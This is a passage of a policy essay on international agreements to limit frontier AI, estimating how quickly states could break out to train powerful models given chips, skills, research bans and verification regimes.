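The distance falls to a quarter from the top row of the table to the bottom, and the breakout time falls to about a ninth. If the speed-up had stayed at 1.3, breakout with the strong models would have taken more than four and a half months. In uranium enrichment, only the distance affects breakout time, because a plant with half the work left takes half the time. The table understates the effect, since a programme could use each improved model to help develop the next, and algorithmic progress elsewhere could shorten the distance further.

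An agreement that permits models just short of the forbidden level could therefore leave much less time than the gap in capability suggests. The two months in the bottom row are shorter than the 72 days the final run takes on 100,000 chips. With permitted models that strong, chip supply would delay the programme more than research would, so a limit on chips would matter more than it does when the models are weak.

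## Skills, and which AI economies could build a frontier model

All these breakout times assume that the government has people who know how to train a frontier model. A country can have thousands of AI start-ups and heavy public use of chatbots but no one who has trained a large model, yet the argument for unavoidable latency is supposed to cover any state with a thriving AI economy.

### From building products to training models

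Most people who work in commercial AI build products on somebody else's model. They connect a chatbot to a company's records, write its instructions and check that its answers are good enough to sell. They can do all this through an interface, without handling the model's weights.

Adapting a model takes more skill. Engineers download an open-weight model, prepare data and train the model further, for instance to improve its performance in a particular language. Singapore's SEA-LION programme has done this with American Llama and Chinese Qwen models, as Ward-Jackson and McBride describe.

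A team training a frontier model from scratch has to design the model, assemble the data, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and then run the reinforcement learning. It also has to judge from small experiments which methods will still work at a hundred times the scale.

The South Korean government had to distinguish making a model from adapting one when it set up a contest to build a national model. The rules excluded models that merely fine-tuned foreign ones, Digital Today reports. Naver Cloud trained its own language model but used parts of Qwen to process images and sound, and the government disqualified it. Naver said it could have replaced those parts at any time, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). Naver clearly had more skill than a developer that only fine-tunes foreign models, so the origin of a model's parts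 is only a rough guide to its developers' skill.

In the notes to Article IX of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give the figures behind their guess of thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do frontier research:

| Group | Estimated size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
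| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Published lists of contributors to models |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and one executive's estimate |

For the third row, they added up the people credited on six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They raised the total from 2,708 to 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish no usable lists. The sum is crude because companies differ in whom they credit. The executive in the last row is David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". His estimate covers only people fit to lead a project, not the many others a project needs.

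Moonshot credited 168 people on its Kimi K2 model and DeepSeek credited 199 on DeepSeek-V3, so a breakout programme may need only a few hundred people. But a country whose AI workers mostly build products might not have that many people with the right skills.

### Knowledge that engineers can't write down

A government without such people could try to learn from published papers and code. Its success would depend on how much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they stay upright.

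In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, published a study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, which appears as a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected the design to be easy once they had the fissile material. An early plan had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because tasks such as casting explosives without cracks proved very hard.

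Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. The Soviets spent some of that time producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the delay is weak evidence about design skill.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because its staff could read Los Alamos's documents and didn't have to build a nuclear industry first. Their first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and they had no successful test until March 1955. But they had tried a new kind of core instead of copying a proven one, which probably explains part of the failure.

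American nuclear weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Some of them were arguing against a nuclear test ban at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of their experience. Every other country's first test also seems to have worked. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their study, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

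Dennis reviewed the same history for an American intelligence journal in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it cost more, take longer and fail more often at the start.

AI researchers probably depend less on tacit knowledge than bomb designers did. They can run thousands of small experiments, and most failures waste only some chip time. They can also copy training software exactly, which nobody can do with an explosive casting. Dennis describes how laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to run PCR, a method of copying DNA, and now buy a machine for it. AI agents may turn much of AI engineering into standard equipment in the same way. But they are still poor at judging which results to trust, and the weapons designers also said they could not write down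 their judgement.

People lose tacit knowledge if they stop using it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons for this reason. A state that closed its frontier programme would still have its researchers the following year. Ten years later, some would have retired and others would have spent the decade working on products. Training smaller, permitted models would keep researchers in practice at some of the work, but not at the largest training runs.

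### How long late entrants took

Several developers started well after OpenAI and Google, and their records give a rough idea of how long it takes to build a competent team:

| | xAI (United States) | Moonshot (China) | Motif (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | March 2023 | March 2023 | February 2025 |
| **Starting assets** | Elon Musk's money; researchers from leading laboratories | An experienced founder; over $1 billion raised within about a year | Engineers from an AI infrastructure company; $17 million |
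| **Model** | Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Motif 3, July 2026 |
| **Time taken** | 28 months | 40 months | 17 months |
| **Position on release** | About a month behind the frontier's trend | Third on a general index | Best open-weight model from outside China |

xAI began with the most. Musk founded it with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and it has raised more than $22 billion, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. It turned a disused factory in Memphis into the world's largest supercomputer in 122 days and soon doubled the number of chips to 200,000, as Booth (2025) reported in TIME. With experienced people, money and chips, it nearly caught the leaders in a little over two years.

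Moonshot took longer and had fewer advanced chips. In November 2025, the American government's centre for testing AI models judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones (CAISI, 2025). Kimi K3 followed eight months later. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index.

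South Korea is closer to the case of a government that decides it wants its own model. It announced its contest in June 2025 with a total budget of about $350 million, and picked five teams that August. For the first round, it rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for three of the teams and spent about $45 million on data. It offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only one accepted. The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI as well as Naver, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported.

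Motif joined as a replacement. It had fewer than thirty people and 768 Nvidia B200 chips, and Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The model scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than the best American open-weight models of the time, but lower than the best Chinese ones, which trailed the leading closed models.

The government eliminated Motif in August because it came last in user tests and expert review. Kan and colleagues think this was a mistake, and point out that the user tests were not blind. But only four points separated the first and fourth teams on the official benchmarks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), so Motif's lead may depend on the choice of test. By then the science ministry was worried that frontier models were developing too fast for the project and was considering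 restructuring it, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

Motif's chips are equivalent to roughly 1,750 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, they could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days, but 10²⁶ would take about four and a half years. The company has shown that a small team can train a good model cheaply, but not that the same team could manage a run a hundred times larger, where new kinds of failure appear.

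These companies stand out because they succeeded, so their times are probably shorter than a typical newcomer's. They also learned from rivals' papers and models. A state that had recently closed a frontier programme would start with better people than xAI did and might well be faster, but one that never had such a programme should expect something closer to South Korea's experience.

Skilled people can also leave. By March 2026, a month after SpaceX bought xAI, only Musk and one other co-founder remained, according to the encyclopedia article *xAI (company)*. Kan and colleagues warn that Motif may have to move abroad to find money and chips. That move would reduce South Korea's latency even if its AI market kept growing.

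### Four kinds of AI economy

AI economies fall roughly into four kinds, according to what they would have at home when a breakout began:

| Kind | What it has at home | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| **User of foreign models** | Engineers who build products | Chips, strong closed models and people who have trained one |
| **Host of foreign-owned data centres** | Many chips | Control of the chips, and people who have trained a large model |
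| **Adapter of open models** | Open weights, some chips and skill in further training | Experience of large runs, and usually enough chips |
| **Maker** | Its own models, and people who trained them | Sometimes enough chips |

The share of people who use AI in a country is a poor guide to whether that country could build a frontier model. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 54 per cent of people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 28.3 per cent in the United States, which ranked 24th in the world. Yet every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI.

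The Emirates is a heavy user of AI and is becoming a host for AI data centers. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced an AI campus of up to five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, with much of the capacity meant for American companies. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi also trains its own Falcon models, though none has reached the frontier. If the Emirati government seized the foreign-owned chips, it would have the computing power but still need a team. It could afford to recruit one, as Musk did, but other governments would probably notice if hundreds of well-known researchers moved to Abu Dhabi.

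Already having the data centre buildings gives a host only a modest head start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that a lagging country with enough chips for a large training run, but nowhere to put them, might need four to twelve months to build a data centre. A host's main advantage is therefore its chips, because foreign suppliers could refuse to sell them to a country that seemed likely to break out.

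South Korea is already a maker, though not of frontier models, and it plans to have far more computing power. In July 2026 it announced a $919 billion programme to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029. At the earlier figure of 140 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, that would power about six million H100s, or nearly a third of the world's stock in May 2026. Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI, which would make the country a host as well. Being both could give South Korea much more latency than its models or its data centres would alone.

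China is the clearest example of an AI model maker outside the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

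A small percentage lead can take months to make up. Stanford's AI Index seems to conflict with a lead of seven months, since it concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). But leading models scored a little over 150 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. On that scale, a 2.7 per cent lead is more than three months of progress, and a seven-month lead is only about 6 per cent.

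China's AI skills are also spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement that closed Moonshot and DeepSeek would leave many people at other Chinese companies who know how to train a strong model.

Scher and colleagues make a rough guess that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next country would probably need a couple of years.

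### Cutting off models and chips

A country that uses foreign models has little latency if its suppliers can cut off its access. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic disabled both models for everybody the same day. It ran them as a shared cloud service and had no practical way to exclude customers by nationality, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. A group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos first. Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after they began, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week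 government standoff* (2026).

Providers can therefore withdraw a model worldwide within hours, but withdrawing it only from foreigners is harder. The government that ordered the ban also cut off its own companies, which may be why the ban didn't last. A provider with a list of customers approved in advance could be more selective, and it could probably block a country more easily than a nationality. Customers in a blocked country might still buy access through a company elsewhere.

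Suppliers may restrict access even without a crisis. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually stop selling direct access to their most capable models. A country that relied on those models would then find it harder to use them for research or distillation.

Rented computing is almost as easy to withdraw if the chips are abroad. The owner can stop the job, leaving the customer with only the weights it has already copied home. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips in member countries under monitoring, but its notes suggest that members could ban both this and access to models through interfaces.

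A foreign owner of chips inside the country can close accounts and stop software support, but can't easily remove the chips before the local government seizes them. A state that owns its chips is even harder to cut off. Suppliers can refuse to sell it more, but AI chips typically last a few years, so an embargo that starts on the day of a breakout would do little to hinder a programme that needs only one year.

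### Europe's case for building latency on purpose

Europe has a large market for AI and some good AI companies, yet Ward-Jackson and McBride think it would struggle if it lost access to American models. They think frontier models are out of Europe's reach because of the money, energy and research required. They cite an estimate that an independent European digital industry would cost $300 billion and take a decade. They also reject simply adopting foreign AI, because it would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on.

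Their alternative is to maintain the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They would start with a smaller coalition, since European countries might never all agree. Each member would first need some national capability, such as a public laboratory or a strong company. Mistral could fill that role for France, while Britain might expand its AI Security Institute or Incubator for AI.

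The coalition would set up a permanent programme, like SEA-LION, to distil and adapt open-weight models. It would pay for shared computing and datasets, and train people in every stage of making a model. Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers, so they could replace a model in an emergency.

The last part of the plan is a rule for deciding when the emergency has begun. Sudden export restrictions might count, or the loss of a model that critical industries depend on. Ward-Jackson and McBride want a commitment modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. They expect that governments without agreed triggers would spend time arguing when they should be building.

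They use "latency" more loosely than an arms control agreement would, because Europe hasn't renounced the model it would build. But the same staff and computers could be used for a breakout. If Europe needs a public programme to assemble them, its large AI market has not supplied them on its own. A government that wanted less latency could decline to fund such a programme and still let its companies sell AI products.

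Motif, a company of fewer than thirty people, trained a strong model with $15 million of computing, which suggests that Ward-Jackson and McBride are partly too pessimistic when they call it "untenable" for Europe to build fully sovereign models from scratch. The figure excludes salaries, and the effort was not fully independent because the chips came from Nvidia. Still, any large European country could afford that much computing many times over, and Mistral already has people who have trained models. Europe probably already has considerable latency for a model at Motif's level. A frontier model would need far more computing and a team with experience of much larger training runs.

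### When a "good enough" model would matter

A defender of the word "any" could reply that a state doesn't need to reach the frontier to gain something important. DW (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips have concentrated on open models built with "good enough" technology, and customers around the world use these models.

The reply is right for some dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 can help with sophisticated cyberattacks even though better American models exist. An agreement that aims to prevent such attacks has to count countries well behind the frontier.

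A state that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has a harder task, because it must build a model better than the best permitted ones. Most users, hosts and adapters have shown no sign that they could do this soon.

Lags are less reassuring under an agreement, however, because they are measured while the leaders keep advancing. South Korea's ministry worried that the frontier was moving too fast for its project to keep up. If an agreement froze the frontier, a country two years behind could keep improving until it caught up, unless the agreement also limited its research and training. Catching up might take longer than two years without new releases to learn from, but some agreements are meant to last for decades.

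## Where proposed agreements draw the line, and the latency each leaves

Four recent designs would slow or stop frontier AI while companies go on selling AI services. They can be used to test the third premise, that no agreement can remove or disable the inputs of a frontier programme without dismantling the industry. One of them, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, would limit training and research in every member country, so that a country that was behind could not use a freeze to catch up. Governments have adopted none of the four, so every breakout time below is an estimate for an untried design.

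### A ceiling on training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Smaller runs would be legal, but those above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could read the training code and data. A central technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

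The draft treaty would let existing models stay in service regardless of how much computing went into them. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling, and nobody could have recalled those with public weights. The draft limits any further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. A company could keep selling the chatbot it had on the day of signing, and adapt it a little, for as long as the treaty lasted.

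Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50 per cent of top speed and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

| Limit | What it applies to | Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent | On the draft's assumptions |
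|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training that needs approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Training of new models | 5 years | 2 years |

These times are for a small cluster outside the monitored sites. In an open breakout, a government would expel the inspectors and take over the monitored chips, which would still be in the country and working. A site with 100,000 of them would pass the ceiling in seven hours. On the estimates given earlier, it could finish a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months to two years, including the experiments. Scher and colleagues concede this risk and rely on other states to step in.

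The treaty's withdrawal terms would reduce latency a little. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. A government that complied would have almost no chips left, but it could ignore the rule and keep everything, much as North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

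Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger measures that would not depend on the withdrawing country's cooperation, but leave them out of the withdrawal terms. The United States and China could each install a switch in the other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. New chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep running, or important data centres could be located in third countries. Under any of these arrangements, the chips would serve customers until a breakout and then stop working, which, according to the third premise, no agreement can achieve.

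The procedures for settling disputes look slow compared with how fast the chips can compute. A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, enough time for 100,000 chips to do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seventeen times the ceiling. A surprise inspection would need the consent of a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could block an inspection of its own sites. Monitoring at the declared sites and each country's own intelligence services would have to make up for these weaknesses.

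### Banning research

A limit on FLOP would gradually lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training outside monitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

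One example of the danger is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the computing needed for a given result to about a seventh. After another advance of that size, sixteen chips could do in about eight months what now takes them five years.

Enforcement would depend mostly on tracking people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do the restricted work and monitor where they work, and auditors would work inside some organisations. The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services would probably notice a large secret effort, but are less sure they would notice one with only a few researchers.

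The ban could lengthen breakout time even though it would leave every chip in place. Experiments take far more computing than the final training run, and a state that broke out after ten years would have to catch up on ten years of experiments with fewer people who had recent experience.

But the draft leaves a gap that has widened since 2025. It allows inference partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues say that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI development would call for controls on inference too, which would be more invasive. Claude Opus 5.5 now plans some experiments more efficiently than human experts. If models like it stayed in service, a government could still have many of the research assistants it would need, even after the treaty had stopped the work of human researchers.

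### Scrapping the chips

The surest way to lengthen an open breakout is to eliminate the chips and the factories that make them. A government would then have to learn to make advanced chips before it could train anything large, which would be slow and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues put the breakout time in this case at a decade or more. They add that the benefit holds only if algorithms do not improve, since better ones would reduce the number of chips a government had to make.

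They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips and the services that run on them. Scrapping all the chips would end most of the industry, so that option is little help in judging how much latency a civilian industry makes unavoidable.

A cap on chip production is a milder version of the same idea. The draft would let its council limit production to replacing old chips and expanding the supply modestly. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but selling chip-making equipment would need the whole council's consent. AI chips last only a few years, but a country that built its own factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many years.

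### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China sign a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for building many more chips and putting them within a rival's reach.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with a count of the world's chips and a temporary halt to all new training, while existing models keep running. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the later stages. The two governments move almost all chips to licensed data centres, and each can send auditors to inspect the other's. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as able as the best human experts,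 the governments pause training again and spend roughly ten years using those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Rodriguez and Cox point out that this pause can go on indefinitely if that work fails.

The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The estimate is that long mainly because it is for superintelligence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which produces a model like those of 2026, would take far less time. In May 2026, 1.5 per cent of the world's stock was about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish that run in ten days. No country would have all of those, but if China had 8 per cent of the world's chips and hid 1.5 per cent of its share, it would have about 24,000 and could finish the run in four months.

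An open breakout would be much faster. On the scenario's default path, with no deal, superintelligence comes only two months after AI that outperforms top experts, which is roughly where Plan A pauses. By then the permitted data centres would also be far larger than today's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's own figures and finds that the last stage of development would run about 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040, so a year's work would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

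Plan A therefore depends on destroying the chips in time. New American data centres would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or bomb them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. Forethought warns that if detection takes several days, the breakout may already be over, or the state may have copied its new models somewhere safe. Countries would also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal, so destruction would return them to roughly their old position rather than to zero.

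For the third premise, the location of the chips matters more than the speed. An American company could sell AI services across the United States from chips in Mongolia, just as a country can run reactors on fuel enriched abroad. The civilian industry would survive, and a government that broke out would have few advanced chips on its own soil. But the scheme would be hard to extend. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of China and others within reach of America, so neither country could stop a European breakout on its own.

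### Publishing the research

Plan A also rejects the research ban. Developers would have to publish their algorithms, experiments and training methods, and governments would forbid particular methods that looked dangerous. Only model weights would stay secret. A member of METR's staff, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, expects this to make rules much easier to write and enforce, because rival companies and outside scientists could see whether anyone was breaking them. Companies would also have to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead.

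Openness adds to latency because countries that are behind learn everything the leaders know, and because every forbidden method stays public, so a government that broke out of an agreement could use it at once. Forethought calls accumulated chips and methods "dry tinder".

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted the opposite policy, secrecy laws like those for nuclear weapons, because open research might find a method that needs very little hardware. Another reader replied that secrecy would leave such a method in the hands of the American and Chinese governments, and each could then use it without the other knowing. Openness does have an advantage here, but only for stability between those two governments, since secrecy would still keep the method from everybody else.

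Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Fewer chips would then be available if the deal collapsed. Governments could also change their minds later, since adding chips is easier than persuading companies to destroy them. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators object, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. A member of the plan's team replied to the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. Until then, nobody can calculate a breakout time for Plan A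 as a whole, because the forbidden capability depends on what the two governments last agreed.

### Pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found the word vague and proposed a definition that August. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Once a company passed that level, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as inference, new applications, research that makes models safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

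This is close to the reallocation in Dean and Larsen's example of a company slowing down. If a company with as many chips as Anthropic had at the end of 2025 made the same cut in capabilities research, it would move about 530,000 H100-equivalents to other work. If it moved them back, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days.

Pacing preserves nearly all of the latency. The company keeps its chips, models and researchers. Those who move to safety research would probably stay in practice, because much of that work also involves training models and running experiments. Companies that already train and serve models in the same data halls could restart the paced research within days. More customers would also justify more data centres. A Semafor column on Plan A argues that today's models could drive years of economic growth if the world built enough capacity to run them. That capacity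 would also be available for a breakout.

This counts against pacing only if pacing is meant to work as arms control. IFP wants a slowdown that is easy to start and reverse, and it expects that paced research might still improve models much faster than today. It also recommends stronger American controls on chips and chip-making equipment. These would reduce rivals' latency but not America's, which a rival government asked to join would presumably notice.

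### Starting from the breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 instead chooses a breakout time first and derives the limits from it, as the Iran deal did. Under those limits, a skilled and well-funded team starting from the permitted models should need at least two to three years to develop gravely dangerous ones, meaning models that could conduct AI research without people or help someone attack with a biological weapon. The supervising authority could lower the permitted level whenever new methods made that estimate too optimistic.

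Only one year of latency is needed, to give slow institutions time to react. The other two years of the planned three are a margin for error, since nobody can forecast AI research as reliably as uranium enrichment. If the estimate is three times too long, the three-year plan still leaves the year needed, while a one-year plan would leave four months.

That margin requires a line well below the dangerous level. Suppose permitted models double the speed of research, as in METR's central estimate for Anthropic. For a breakout time of two years, researchers without AI help would then have to be four years from the dangerous level, and for three years, they would have to be six years from it. By the proposal's own forecast, fully automated AI research was only one to two years away at the current pace. A freeze at the best models of September 2026 would therefore have fallen short of the target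 breakout time, unless it also cut the number of chips available.

The proposal would therefore have companies destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. It also allows a trade between models and chips, so an agreement that kept a stronger model might need to halve the number of chips any one organisation could hold. Negotiators made a similar trade between Iran's uranium stockpile and its centrifuges.

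Destroying a closed model cannot set anyone back further than the best open model. The open Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the closed Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and somewhat further behind on most other measures, so withdrawing Fable 5.1 might gain only months. This option loses value as open models improve, and after that only limits on chips and research can lengthen breakout time.

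The four designs measure a breakout towards different goals, so the times in this table are not directly comparable:

| Design | What it restricts | What a government would still have | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research on general methods and chips | Monitored chips, existing models, researchers | Five years to 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 chips; seven hours on 100,000 seized ones |
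| The same, with chips and factories scrapped | All large-scale use of AI chips | Stored models, researchers | A decade or more |
| Plan A | Training outside audited sites; models above a rising ceiling | Published methods, researchers, stored chips; new data centres abroad | Over a decade on hidden chips; weeks or less if the data centres survive |
| Pacing | Automated research above a risk threshold, through incentives | Everything | Days to restart the research |
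| September 2026 proposal | Models too close to the dangerous level; large holdings of chips | Weaker models, fewer chips, researchers | Two to three years intended, one year as a minimum |

The third premise looks false for chips, at least on paper. An agreement could place them abroad or make them depend on a rival's permission to run, and customers would still be able to use AI. The premise is much closer to true for published models and researchers' knowledge, which none of the proposed agreements can remove. The draft treaty restricts their use, and Plan A adds to the published knowledge.

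### What inspectors would learn

All the designs that would bind rivals need inspectors or sensors where companies and armies keep secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley opens with this episode and connects it to a 2020 argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later war.

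To confirm the size of a training run at a mixed-use data centre, a monitor might ask how many chips it has, how they are connected and how busy they have been. The answers would also reveal which sites do secret government work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. Even repeated confirmations that a site had obeyed the rules, with no other detail, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

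The problem is worst for an agreement that limits breakout time directly, because its monitors have to estimate how fast a state could mobilise. Negotiators in the Iran nuclear talks could estimate breakout time largely by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. An estimate for AI would need to cover chips, networks, unreleased models and the skill of the researchers, which would give a fairly complete picture of a rival's strengths.

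Daley worries most that these difficulties worsen each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better sensors don't necessarily help, because they are also more useful for spying.

To protect customers' secrets, Plan A would keep data centres that serve customers private while opening those that train models, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The critical essay on Plan A argues that this would give customers little privacy. Services that are certain to keep no record of what users ask would get at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and governments would have the physical means to read most of the rest. Plan A's defender replied that the plan would still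 work with many more private chips.

### Proving compliance and little else

Governments may be able to agree on inspections that reveal only part of what happens at a site. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh vehicles and X-ray some of them at the gates of a former missile factory, but not enter the factory. They learned little beyond whether a missile was leaving. Scher and colleagues propose similar limits for AI. Inspectors could read training code at the site but not carry any data away, and military data centres would have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

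Cryptography might narrow the disclosure further, since a chip could produce a record showing that a run stayed below the ceiling without revealing the model or the method. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected government should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state, and no protocol can stop that state from combining the results with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

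A narrow answer also helps an inspector only if they asked the right question. According to Planned Obsolescence, when METR assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. The companies then decided what to redact. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. This is a bigger problem for a ban on research than for a compute ceiling. An inspector checking a ceiling knows what to ask, but the dangerous method in banned research may be one that nobody outside the laboratory has thought of.

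Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic that near-term research can reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries it raises. The exception is AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed rules would face severe political obstacles. IFP wants the American government to start now, with prizes, test sites and one data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything it does.

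Estimates of how long the monitoring technology will take vary. The AI Futures Project allows one or two years for the monitoring equipment in Plan A. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip security features that could withstand a capable government, and had seen little progress towards them by late 2025. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the later ban on all nuclear tests took two decades. In the meantime, the draft treaty requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check well enough. How much of the civilian industry could keep running would then depend on how much its government would let foreigners see.

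## How breakout time shrinks while an agreement holds

An agreement can lose much of its protection even if nobody breaks it. Companies may keep buying chips to serve their customers, and researchers may keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. As a result, a state that would have needed a year to break out when it signed might need only six months two years later.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

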